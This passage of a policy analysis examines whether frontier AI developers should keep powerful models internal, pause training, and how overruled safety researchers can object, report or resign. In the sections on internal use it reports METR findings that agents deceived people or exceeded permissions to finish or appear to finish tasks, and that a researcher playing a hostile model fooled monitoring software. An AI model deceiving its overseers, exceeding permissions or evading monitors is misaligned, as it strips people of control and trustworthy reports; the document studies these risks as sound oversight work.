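Two dozen people are enough to show that a serious argument was under way. Public evidence also supports what they said about how powerful the unreleased models were. An Anthropic mathematician had just used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce hundreds of other mathematical results.

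The claim that nobody can reliably contain the models is harder to assess because readers don't know which models the sources meant, how the companies tested them or which safeguards were switched off. A model that escaped from one badly built test environment and a model that defeated every control its developer could devise would both fit the description, but they call for very different responses. An employee can report what an executive said or did, but can only infer the executive's motives.

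The sources may also be unusually worried, since contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. Axios' headline called the models "too powerful to ever release", which went further than the article. The article reports that many employees believe the companies cannot release the models safely, but some of its sources expected that to change.

Several people at the two companies have expressed related worries under their own names, some before the article appeared. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026) reports that Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned the same month that models were getting better at telling when people were watching them. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI asked rival developers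 to agree on limits for their most powerful models. Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026) reports that Sam Altman quickly backed the idea.

Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week training delay six days after the Axios article. Earlier, after the company's stock market debut, he had said that rapid development and safety do not necessarily conflict, and that Anthropic would not speed up training or deployment until it was confident enough that its models were safe and under human control.

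These statements confirm that the worry extends to senior staff. However, any recommendations in them are for a slower pace or conditions on further progress, which is much less than the most alarmed anonymous sources wanted.

### The case for internal use only

A developer has far fewer employees than customers, knows who its employees are, and can record everything a model does for them. If the main danger is a stranger asking for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack, keeping the model inside the company removes nearly all of that danger. Competitors also cannot train their own models on its outputs. The company can still use the model to study misalignment, look for flaws in its own software, and build the safeguards that a later release would need.

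This case assumes that thieves cannot get the weights, that no employee will misuse the model, and that the model will not cause harm by itself. The last assumption is the weakest, partly because a model often has more dangerous access inside the company than outside it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) highlights the "privileged tasks" that developers give such models, including AI research, producing training data, testing other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A customer's copy normally has no access to this work. A misaligned model doing these tasks could leave exploitable flaws in code or tamper with its successors, a danger that Anthropic's policy describes.

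The best evidence about the danger comes from a pilot study by METR. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR studied whether the models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. It expected that limit to weaken substantially within months.

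METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains the findings behind this judgement. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but they were much worse at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial tests, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

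METR also sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for three weeks and, playing a hostile model, attack the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, which would have exposed the plan almost immediately. A model that needs to reason in writing cannot plan so privately, so METR thought the same attack would be very hard for the models of the time.

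That reassurance depends on models writing down their plans, and the Axios sources said the newest models were ceasing to do so. If the sources are right, the most reassuring part of METR's findings was out of date by November.

METR acknowledged that each company could leave the study at any point without METR disclosing it, and could redact private information before publication. METR also said it sometimes withheld an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. Because the study found a plausible danger despite this leniency, it is fairly strong evidence that the danger is real.

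Monitoring has to be very good to make heavy internal use safe. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day and attempt something seriously harmful in one task per million. That is about 37 attempts a year. If the monitors stop 99% of these attempts, there is still a 31% chance that at least one succeeds within the year. If the model can evade the monitors half the time, about 18 attempts succeed.

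Anthropic's reply is therefore right about misalignment, and OpenAI had made a similar point in August, writing that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities. But the reply does not show that releasing a model is safer. A company that releases a model also uses it internally, before and after the launch, so it faces the same internal risks plus those from outsiders. In terms of direct risks alone, keeping a model internal is at least as safe as releasing it. The serious objections concern the other effects of a company no longer releasing its best models.

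### Faster research behind closed doors

A company that withholds its strongest model can use more of its computing power for research. If it had been using 60% of its computers to serve customers and 40% for research, moving half of the customers' share would raise research to 70%, an increase of three-quarters. This may also be profitable. In a 2025 interview, a researcher who had worked at a frontier company estimated that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would cost $1 million in salaries.

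Internal-only use could worsen the fourth threat described at the beginning, faster research. Anthropic was already developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an independent analysis described in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). That figure alone does not show how much of the gain came from AI. A company that gave up sales would also have less money for new computers, but a large one could probably avoid much of that loss by continuing to sell weaker models.

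The public would also know less about what was coming. If AI doubled the speed of a company's research, a three-month delay in releasing each model would leave outsiders six months of ordinary progress behind, and a year without releases would leave them two years behind. Governments, hospitals and software maintainers would have little experience with a model that capable if it later escaped, if thieves stole it or if the company decided to release it after all.

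Developers have built much of their safety work around launches, which prompt them to finish tests, publish results and invite outside scrutiny. Without a launch, a company may find it easier to postpone this work. OpenAI's framework, for instance, requires safeguards against misuse of a High-level model only before release. METR argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is a much more promising way to find misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes on sale. A company that kept its strongest models internal would need such regular reviews, because those models would have no launch to prompt the work.

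Finally, whoever controls the only copy of a much stronger model gains an advantage over everyone else. The company could use it to develop the next model, enter other industries or influence politics. A few insiders could also use it for purposes that the rest of the company would reject. Giving the government access would provide a check on the company but would concentrate power in the government. Keeping a model internal is easier to defend as a temporary measure with outside reviewers, because that carries much less of this danger than a permanent restriction.

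### What AI researchers expected

Researchers had predicted such secrecy a year earlier, but expected it mostly for reasons unrelated to safety. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers to discuss AI that can do AI research, and interviewed the 25 who agreed (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Seven worked at frontier companies and four had done so before. Nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or for non-profits.

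Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would depend on the company. According to the paper's abstract, 17 out of 25 had the looser expectation that companies or governments would increasingly reserve such systems for their own use.

| Expected outcome | Reason | Interviews in which it came up |
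|---|---|---|
| Internal | Releasing the model would help competitors | 12 |
| Internal | Computing power is scarce and worth more in research | 10 |
| Internal | The abilities could spread to people the company does not trust | 6 |
| Public | The company needs revenue and investment | 10 |
| Public | Governments would intervene | 7 |
| Public | The company's business model or culture favours openness | 6 |

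The competitive motive came up twice as often as security. A company that keeps its best model to itself may therefore be acting cautiously, or it may have found a more profitable use for the model, and outsiders cannot tell which from that decision alone. Whether the company also limits its own use of the model is more revealing, because the danger that justifies withholding a model is also a reason to restrict research with it.

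The start-up founder among those interviewed thought people overrate the chance of such secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need to show investors growing revenue. Later events have supported both sides. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, then released a model of the same class two months later.

The study shows how some well-informed people reasoned, but it can't be used to estimate what most AI researchers think. The sample was not random, and only 14% of those invited took part. The interviewers recruited ten participants through personal contacts and recommendations. They used Claude to sort answers into the categories behind the 50% and 20% figures, and with 20 people, each answer counts for five percentage points. The participants were also making predictions, and several who expected internal use considered it dangerous. One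 called it "a big risk factor, because there's just less information".

### What the law makes companies disclose

Legislators have begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. Charnock and colleagues compare California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with European AI law.

| Rules | Requirements that cover internal use | Where the details go |
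|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A published framework that covers risk from internal use, including models that get around oversight; summaries of risk assessments every three months; reports of critical safety incidents | The framework is public, while the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| RAISE Act | A framework that covers the same internal risk; summaries every three months | The summaries are confidential |
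| EU Code of Practice | A description of how the company uses a model, including to develop or test other models; reports of serious incidents | Regulators |

Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company must also explain in its framework how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to use a frontier model extensively inside the company. The law does not require it to get permission for such use or to have an outsider test the model.

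The rules leave companies considerable freedom over what to report. None of them requires a company to tell the public how far its best internal model is ahead of its products, how long its agents work without supervision, or what share of its computing power those agents use.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. Their four priorities are the suspicious behaviour a company looks for and how it will respond, the main differences in ability between its internal and public models, the safeguards on internal use, and the share of changes to its training systems that a human expert reviews. The last is especially useful because a misaligned model could influence its successor through a change that no person had reviewed.

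Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A description of their monitoring could help an attacker or a model evade it. If a company disclosed that it had moved much of its computing to internal research, its rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted reviewers. This would protect most secrets, but the public would have to trust the reviewers, as it did with METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic.

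Some voluntary disclosures suggest that companies can safely publish more than the law requires. Anthropic revealed that its staff estimated an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, and that it spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment before making it widely available to employees. Outsiders can learn from the productivity figure that internal use matters, but a fourfold gain does not make AI improve four times as fast if staff are waiting for experiments to run. The 24-hour test is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can learn little from its length without knowing what would have made the company stop.

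Outsiders also cannot check what a company reports about a model they have never used. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later compare their statements with the facts. That seems optimistic for a model that nobody outside the company ever sees, since the facts might emerge only after an accident.

### Narrow products instead of general access

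Mills also describes a compromise in which the companies keep their strongest models internal but sell products built on them for business, science, mathematics and other fields. A chemist might submit a problem and get back a proposed drug molecule, but could not chat with the model or give it other tasks.

A narrow product does only what its designers have allowed, whereas a general model such as Claude Fable 5 answers anything except what its filters catch. If nobody has thought of a kind of misuse, a filter will probably let it through, but a narrow product will probably be unable to carry it out. The narrow product also cannot do the many useful things its designers did not think of. One researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that AI companies have strong reasons to trade with the rest of the world, because they know much less than their customers about every subject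 except AI.

The compromise works only if the company can separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. This is easy for a product that proves theorems, much harder for one that designs proteins, and perhaps impossible for one that finds software flaws, since a report that helps a defender fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it. It also requires that customers cannot recover the model's general abilities with cleverly worded questions or by training their own model on its answers.

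Narrow products mainly protect against misuse by outsiders. They do little about a misaligned model, which still runs inside the company and now also produces work that customers rely on. How much this matters depends on whether customers can check the work. A computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so the proof is safe to use even if the model that wrote it is untrustworthy. In a large program, however, a capable model could hide a flaw that reviewers would miss. The companies could therefore start with products whose results are easy to verify, which the recent proofs suggest could be valuable.

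Selling narrow products also brings in revenue, which makes it easier for a company to keep the general model private. It does not slow AI research inside the company, though, and it gives the company even more say over which industries benefit.

### Ceasing to train stronger models

People who want to stop training believe that developers do not know how to control a model much more capable than themselves. They add that tests and monitoring will become less informative as models get better at deception, so a company may not be able to tell when a model has become too capable to control. If both are true, withholding the finished model comes too late, because it could already have deceived its testers, copied itself or interfered with the company's research, and the decision whether to train it is the last one that people are certain to control.

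The case for stopping is stronger if the risk builds up over time. Suppose each new generation of models has a 3% chance of escaping human control for good. The total risk is 26% after ten generations (1 − 0.97^10), but only 6% if developers stop after two. A temporary pause could also help. If it allowed researchers to halve the risk of every generation, the risk over ten would fall to 14%. Someone who thinks researchers will learn very little from a pause lacks this reason to restart, and should favour a longer stop.

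Ending training would address loss of control and the acceleration of AI research more directly than the other two options, since it would prevent more dangerous models from existing. It would do nothing about models already trained. Thieves could still steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and it could misbehave during internal work. A company that kept using it for AI research would also develop better methods for training the next model, so progress might jump when training resumed. A stop intended to gain time therefore needs limits on internal research as well.

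Critics reply that rivals would carry on, which is the argument Anthropic used when it dropped its promise to pause. In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman made the same point and described OpenAI's own pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that executives at both companies also warn that China could overtake American developers if the United States refused to build very powerful AI. President Trump called the appeals for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the country against China.

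Like other arguments from marginal risk, the reply about rivals is weaker for loss of control than for misuse. If five companies each run the same risk of losing control of a model, one company that stops removes about a fifth of the danger, or less if its researchers and investors move to the other four. That benefit is real but small compared with what the company gives up. The argument about China also assumes that the winner of the race will be able to control what it has built, which supporters of a stop dispute. Their position is more convincing as a case for stopping together than as advice to a single company whose lead is only a few months.

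Another reply, from Pachocki, is that defenders need strong models before attackers get them. OpenAI calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders have the advantage, which stopping training would waste. A similar argument is that some forms of misalignment may appear only in stronger models, so safety researchers cannot study them until somebody trains those models.

Defenders would keep the models they have, however, and by May 2026 those were already finding flaws in open-source software faster than volunteers could fix them. Safety researchers also have plenty of unexplained behaviour to study in current models. Both arguments weaken the longer a stop lasts and the closer attackers come to having stronger models, which is a good reason to set a date for reviewing the stop.

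Developers can also pause training until a condition is met. OpenAI, for example, wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under a strict version, training would stop by default and resume only when the developer showed that it understood the model well enough. Both sides of the internal debate could accept this rule in principle, since those who think the problem is solvable would expect to meet the condition and those who think it insoluble would expect training to end. They would still have to agree on who judges the evidence, and the developer is a poor choice because it wants to build its next model.

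## What safety researchers do when they are overruled

As long as developers judge the evidence about their own models, some of their researchers will lose arguments about whether to train or release them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of an organisation that is going wrong can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). The threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more to people they might lose. But the members who care most are often the first to leave, and the organisation then loses its best critics.

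### Arguing inside the company

Most dissent happens in meetings and messages that outsiders never see. It does the dissenter little harm, and it can come early enough to change a plan. The Anthropic researchers who could not interpret their Claude 3.7 Sonnet result got ten more days because nobody had yet decided against them. OpenAI's testers complained about GPT-4o after the launch date was set, and they mainly got a promise of more time for later models.

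A researcher who only argues against a decision has little legal protection. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", so they can dismiss someone for any reason the law does not forbid. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, points out that internal policies do not create enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which calls for stronger whistleblower laws, describes a dismissal that followed an objection. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The dispute was not about catastrophic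 risk. Neither outsiders nor colleagues considering whether to object to a launch can tell who is right, and that uncertainty may be enough to keep those colleagues quiet.

In internal arguments, safety researchers also tend to face claims about competitors. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. Researchers can persuade their colleagues on every point about a model and still be overruled because of a prediction about a rival that nobody involved can check.

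### Formal and anonymous reports

A formal report leaves a record, and someone has to answer it. Some companies do not publish their policies for handling such reports. In a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI supplied a link to its whistleblowing policy, while Anthropic and xAI said they had unpublished policies.

Anthropic has since published its policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting service, and outside research partners and testing organisations seem to be able to use it too. In February 2026 Anthropic gave employees a revised version of the policy, which it made public on 24 March. Anthropic says the revision adds reporting channels, matches version 3.0 of the scaling policy and lets employees ask informally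 whether something might be a violation. The informal route is useful because a researcher is often unsure what the scaling policy forbids and may not want to accuse a colleague to find out.

The channel covers only breaches of that policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published when AIWI wrote. An employee could use the channel to report that management had relied on marginal risk without the approval of the board and the Trust, or had put misleading statements in a risk report. Someone who thinks a release is reckless but within the rules has no breach to report. Because version 3.0 turned several firm promises into recommendations, fewer decisions can now breach the policy.

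OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let employees report concerns to their manager, human resources, the legal team or an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024 and says its policy prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to approach government agencies. The Information reported that OpenAI has since revised the policy, after Anthropic took similar steps. The revised version has separate procedures for misconduct and for AI safety concerns. This suits an overruled researcher better, since they may have a serious concern about a model without believing that anyone has behaved badly.

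California's SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger or breaches of the law. The developer must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken.

Anonymity is weak protection in a small team. If six people have seen a test result, a report that quotes it could have come from only six people. AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This shows that internal reporting can be risky, but not that it is riskier than reporting externally. If 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up 95% of the cases even if both routes were equally risky.

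### Going to the board

Directors can overrule management, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can postpone a release, so a dissenter achieves more by persuading them than by persuading a manager. Complaints from senior leaders contributed to the OpenAI board's short-lived dismissal of Altman in 2023. Those leaders dealt with directors as part of their jobs, but a researcher three levels down may never have met one.

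SB 53 gives such researchers an indirect route to the board. At least once a quarter, a large developer must share the reports from its anonymous channel, and its responses, with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for managers to hide a complaint, but quarterly sharing may be too slow to affect a release. OpenAI tested GPT-4o in one week and released Astra 27 days after first saying that the model might be Critical. The directors might not have read a report filed at the start of either period until after the launch. A researcher with an urgent objection would need to contact a director personally, giving up any anonymity.

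### Reporting to a regulator

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects any employee who tells a government agency about a suspected violation of the law. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, an employee can report the company for skipping a test that its framework requires. Employees can also report materially misleading public statements about catastrophic risk. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that employees were not previously protected when they corrected a company's statements about its safety framework. But breaking a promise that appears only in a company's voluntary framework may not count as a violation.

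A smaller group may also report dangers when no law has been broken. These "covered employees" are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate.

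It is not clear who belongs to this group. The Institute for Law & AI thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could limit it to the few who handle catastrophic risks. Coxon worked on training models, and someone in that job might see something alarming and have no protection for reporting it. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators also removed contractors from the bill. Companies often hire them to attack their models in safety tests.

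An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees because a company can nearly always produce another reason for firing someone. The court can also order temporary protection while the case continues and make the company pay the employee's lawyers. The state's own fine is small, at most $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53 treats a developer as large, takes in that much about every ten minutes.

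Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing who was eligible and weakening the safeguards. "Illusion" is a fair description of the protection for warnings about a dangerous but lawful release, though it is too strong for the law as a whole, which lets every employee report a breach of the company's own framework. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a company has broken the law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 sets no level of risk above which release is illegal, so a researcher could make a protected report and convince the official who reads it without stopping the release.

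Other states have followed California to different degrees. New York's original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but the legislature removed that section in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's general whistleblower law already covers contractors and warnings about public danger, which limits the loss. Illinois copied California's approach in a law that its governor signed in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's whistleblower provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

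| Law | Who may warn of a danger that breaks no law | How serious the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident |
| Illinois, from 2027 | The same group | The same |
| New York, general law | Employees and contractors in any industry | Significant harm, even to one person |
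| Federal proposal, June 2026 version | AI employees and contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security |

U.S. senators introduced the federal proposal in May 2025 as the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate the gap the proposal would fill. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test and warned a government body.

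The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic supported California's SB 53. The first public evidence of whether employees use that law should come in 2027, when the state's Attorney General must start publishing anonymised information about their reports each year.

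### Speaking publicly

None of these provisions in SB 53 protects someone who goes to a newspaper or posts on social media. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

Journalists revealed the terms in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI removed them and released former employees from existing promises, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it. According to AIWI, Anthropic also dropped similar terms from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce old ones against employees who raised safety concerns.

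In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. They argued in a letter that the company's agreements could have penalised workers who took concerns to federal regulators and made them give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*. In a letter to Altman, Grassley (2024) worried that the agreements "may be stifling your employees from making protected disclosures". It is not publicly known whether the SEC acted.

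Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. They said that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but that many of the risks that worried them did not yet involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise them, to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns to boards and regulators, and to welcome open criticism. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* also lists a request that companies not retaliate against people who go public. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was essential.

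SB 53 later adopted part of this programme, including the anonymous channel and the right to report some dangers even when no law has been broken. The Assembly's analysis of the bill quotes the letter, which suggests that it had some influence. The legislators left out protection for public disclosure, the part that would have helped Kokotajlo.

By September 2026, some employees were speaking out under their own names without resigning. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him while still leading alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, also quotes Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on cognitive oversight. Speaking for himself, Marks wrote that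 "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

These are strong statements for current employees to make, and Anthropic deserves some credit for a culture in which people make them. But employees who respect confidentiality can't publish the test results or internal messages behind their opinions, so the public learns that well-placed people are afraid but has to guess how good their reasons are.

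### Resigning, and the reasons people gave

A researcher who resigns loses a salary, any unvested shares and all direct influence over the next model. Hirschman observed that leaving an organisation does not free someone from harm that it does to everyone. A researcher who leaves an AI company for fear of a catastrophe is as exposed to it as before, which helps to explain why so many keep arguing after they have left.

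Few prominent departures were about a particular release. William Saunders, who left OpenAI in February 2024, is a partial exception. He complained about rushed safety work before a shipping date, but he was describing a pattern rather than one release.

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, the week GPT-4o launched. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He did not single out GPT-4o. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it. The company then broke up Leike's team and moved its work to other groups.

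Two resignations in the same week of February 2026 made headlines together, but the complaints behind them were quite different. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was exploring advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to influence users in ways "we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent". She was objecting to a product decision, and her objection was not based on catastrophic risk. According to ABC15's *AI safety shake-up*, OpenAI had previously said it was looking for sustainable sources of revenue, and it did not respond to a request for comment on her essay.

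Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to let values truly govern actions. NE Herald's *'World in peril'* quotes him as seeing danger both in AI and in "a whole series of interconnected crises". Some commentators took the letter to mean that Anthropic had compromised on safety. In the published passages, Sharma does not name a model, a release or a broken rule.

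By August 2026 several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had left. Axios named Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. Axios gave no reason for any of the departures. They happened while OpenAI was dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, but people also leave jobs because they are tired or have a better offer, so the departures are poor evidence of a protest.

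Coxon cited the race between AI companies when he resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought that staff at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

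Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his first shares would have vested, so it is hard to argue that he was advertising the company's technology for his own profit. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he had criticised it at least as harshly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" in future. His resignation is good evidence of what people inside the companies believe, but it is not an accusation about any release.

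### Founding or joining a rival

The largest departure in the industry led to the founding of Anthropic. In December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei and several colleagues were leaving to start a new project. The founders have cited concerns about governance and about the hurried products described earlier. OpenAI publicly supported the move and said the group had told it that the project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

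California law makes it fairly easy for researchers to leave and join or start a competitor, because it voids nearly all noncompete agreements. Money is a greater obstacle, because starting a frontier company takes billions of dollars. Joining an existing rival is more realistic. Jan Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI.

A rival can try things that the original company would not. Anthropic, for example, published the first safety framework. By Amodei's account, it also had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back for fear of starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Founders can control when their own company releases a model, but not when other companies do.

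Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which they thought was in too much of a hurry. Their new company released Claude in March 2023 and went on to compete at the frontier. Less than six years after the founders' departure, Coxon left Anthropic because it was locked in a race. He did not accuse it of the faults he saw at OpenAI, and its staff may well be more careful. But a rival founded for the sake of caution is still a competitor, and it gives the others a reason to go faster.

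### Whether dissent changes what a company does

The dissenters' clearest success was defeating OpenAI's exit agreements. They had documents and a specific demand, and the company had no good public defence and little to lose by conceding. An objection to a major release usually lacks most of these advantages, because the evidence is confidential, reasonable colleagues disagree, and a delay is expensive.

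As far as the public record shows, none of these resignations led a company to postpone or withdraw a model. GPT-4o stayed on sale after Leike left. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in August 2026, after a wave of departures and the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, but attributed it to the Hugging Face break-in. Andrew Freedman's view that more researchers would have left without a pause fits Hirschman's idea that people's objections carry more weight when they might leave. But Freedman is an outsider drawing an inference, and the break-in alone would explain the pause. Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay in training on 30 November, after Coxon's resignation in September and six days after Axios reported alarm among the company's staff. The reasons he gave, alignment and security, were also the staff's concerns, so the staff may have influenced him without public credit.

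Supporters of resignation can point to its effect on people outside the company. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the next day. It contained little new, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that others had issued such warnings before. But it drew public confirmation from Hubinger and Marks that voters and legislators would not otherwise have had. Coxon also urged researchers still at AI companies, including his former colleagues, to consider whether to "put your head down" or "call for different conditions".

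The case for staying is that a researcher can influence later decisions. If a researcher has a 5% chance of improving each release decision, the chance of improving at least one of the next ten is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Resigning gives up that chance in exchange for one brief period of attention, unless the replacement is equally cautious and persuasive.

Departures can also distort a company's risk assessments, such as Anthropic's survey of 16 staff members on automated research. If the four most worried people in such a group left and less worried people replaced them, the survey would produce a lower estimate of risk for the same models, even if the company had silenced no one.

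Safety researchers who stay after being overruled can also lose influence. Hirschman saw this happen to American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. They told themselves that things would be worse without them, and their colleagues learned to expect their objections and discount them. The same may happen to a safety researcher who objects to every launch and stays after each one. One protection is to decide in advance what would justify leaving, such as a release without a required test, and to tell a manager. The threat to resign is then credible, and the manager knows how to prevent the resignation.

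The effect of a departure depends on who leaves and whether they explain why. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and had little power over its releases, so the company lost little internal caution, while the public gained a prominent witness. A head of safety systems has far more influence, so if one leaves over a dispute about risk without saying so, the company loses more caution and the public learns nothing about the dispute.

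## Proposals to move the decision outside the company, and government intervention

A researcher who opposes a release and a manager who supports it may both want someone outside the company to set the limit. The researcher wants a rule that the company cannot waive when a launch date approaches, and the manager may be willing to wait if competitors have to wait too. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* collects some of the remarks that OpenAI employees with both outlooks made about *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026. Leo Gao wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to slow down. Vie McCoy was "not in favor of stopping", but wanted the government to do what was "not possible for the labs to do on their own". Jason Wolfe thought that democratic processes should decide the pace of progress.

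Competition law gives companies another reason to want a public rule. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, warned that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust problems. Competitors who privately agree to hold back their products may be breaking the law even if their aim is safety, but they can all obey a government limit without that legal risk.

### The race as a game

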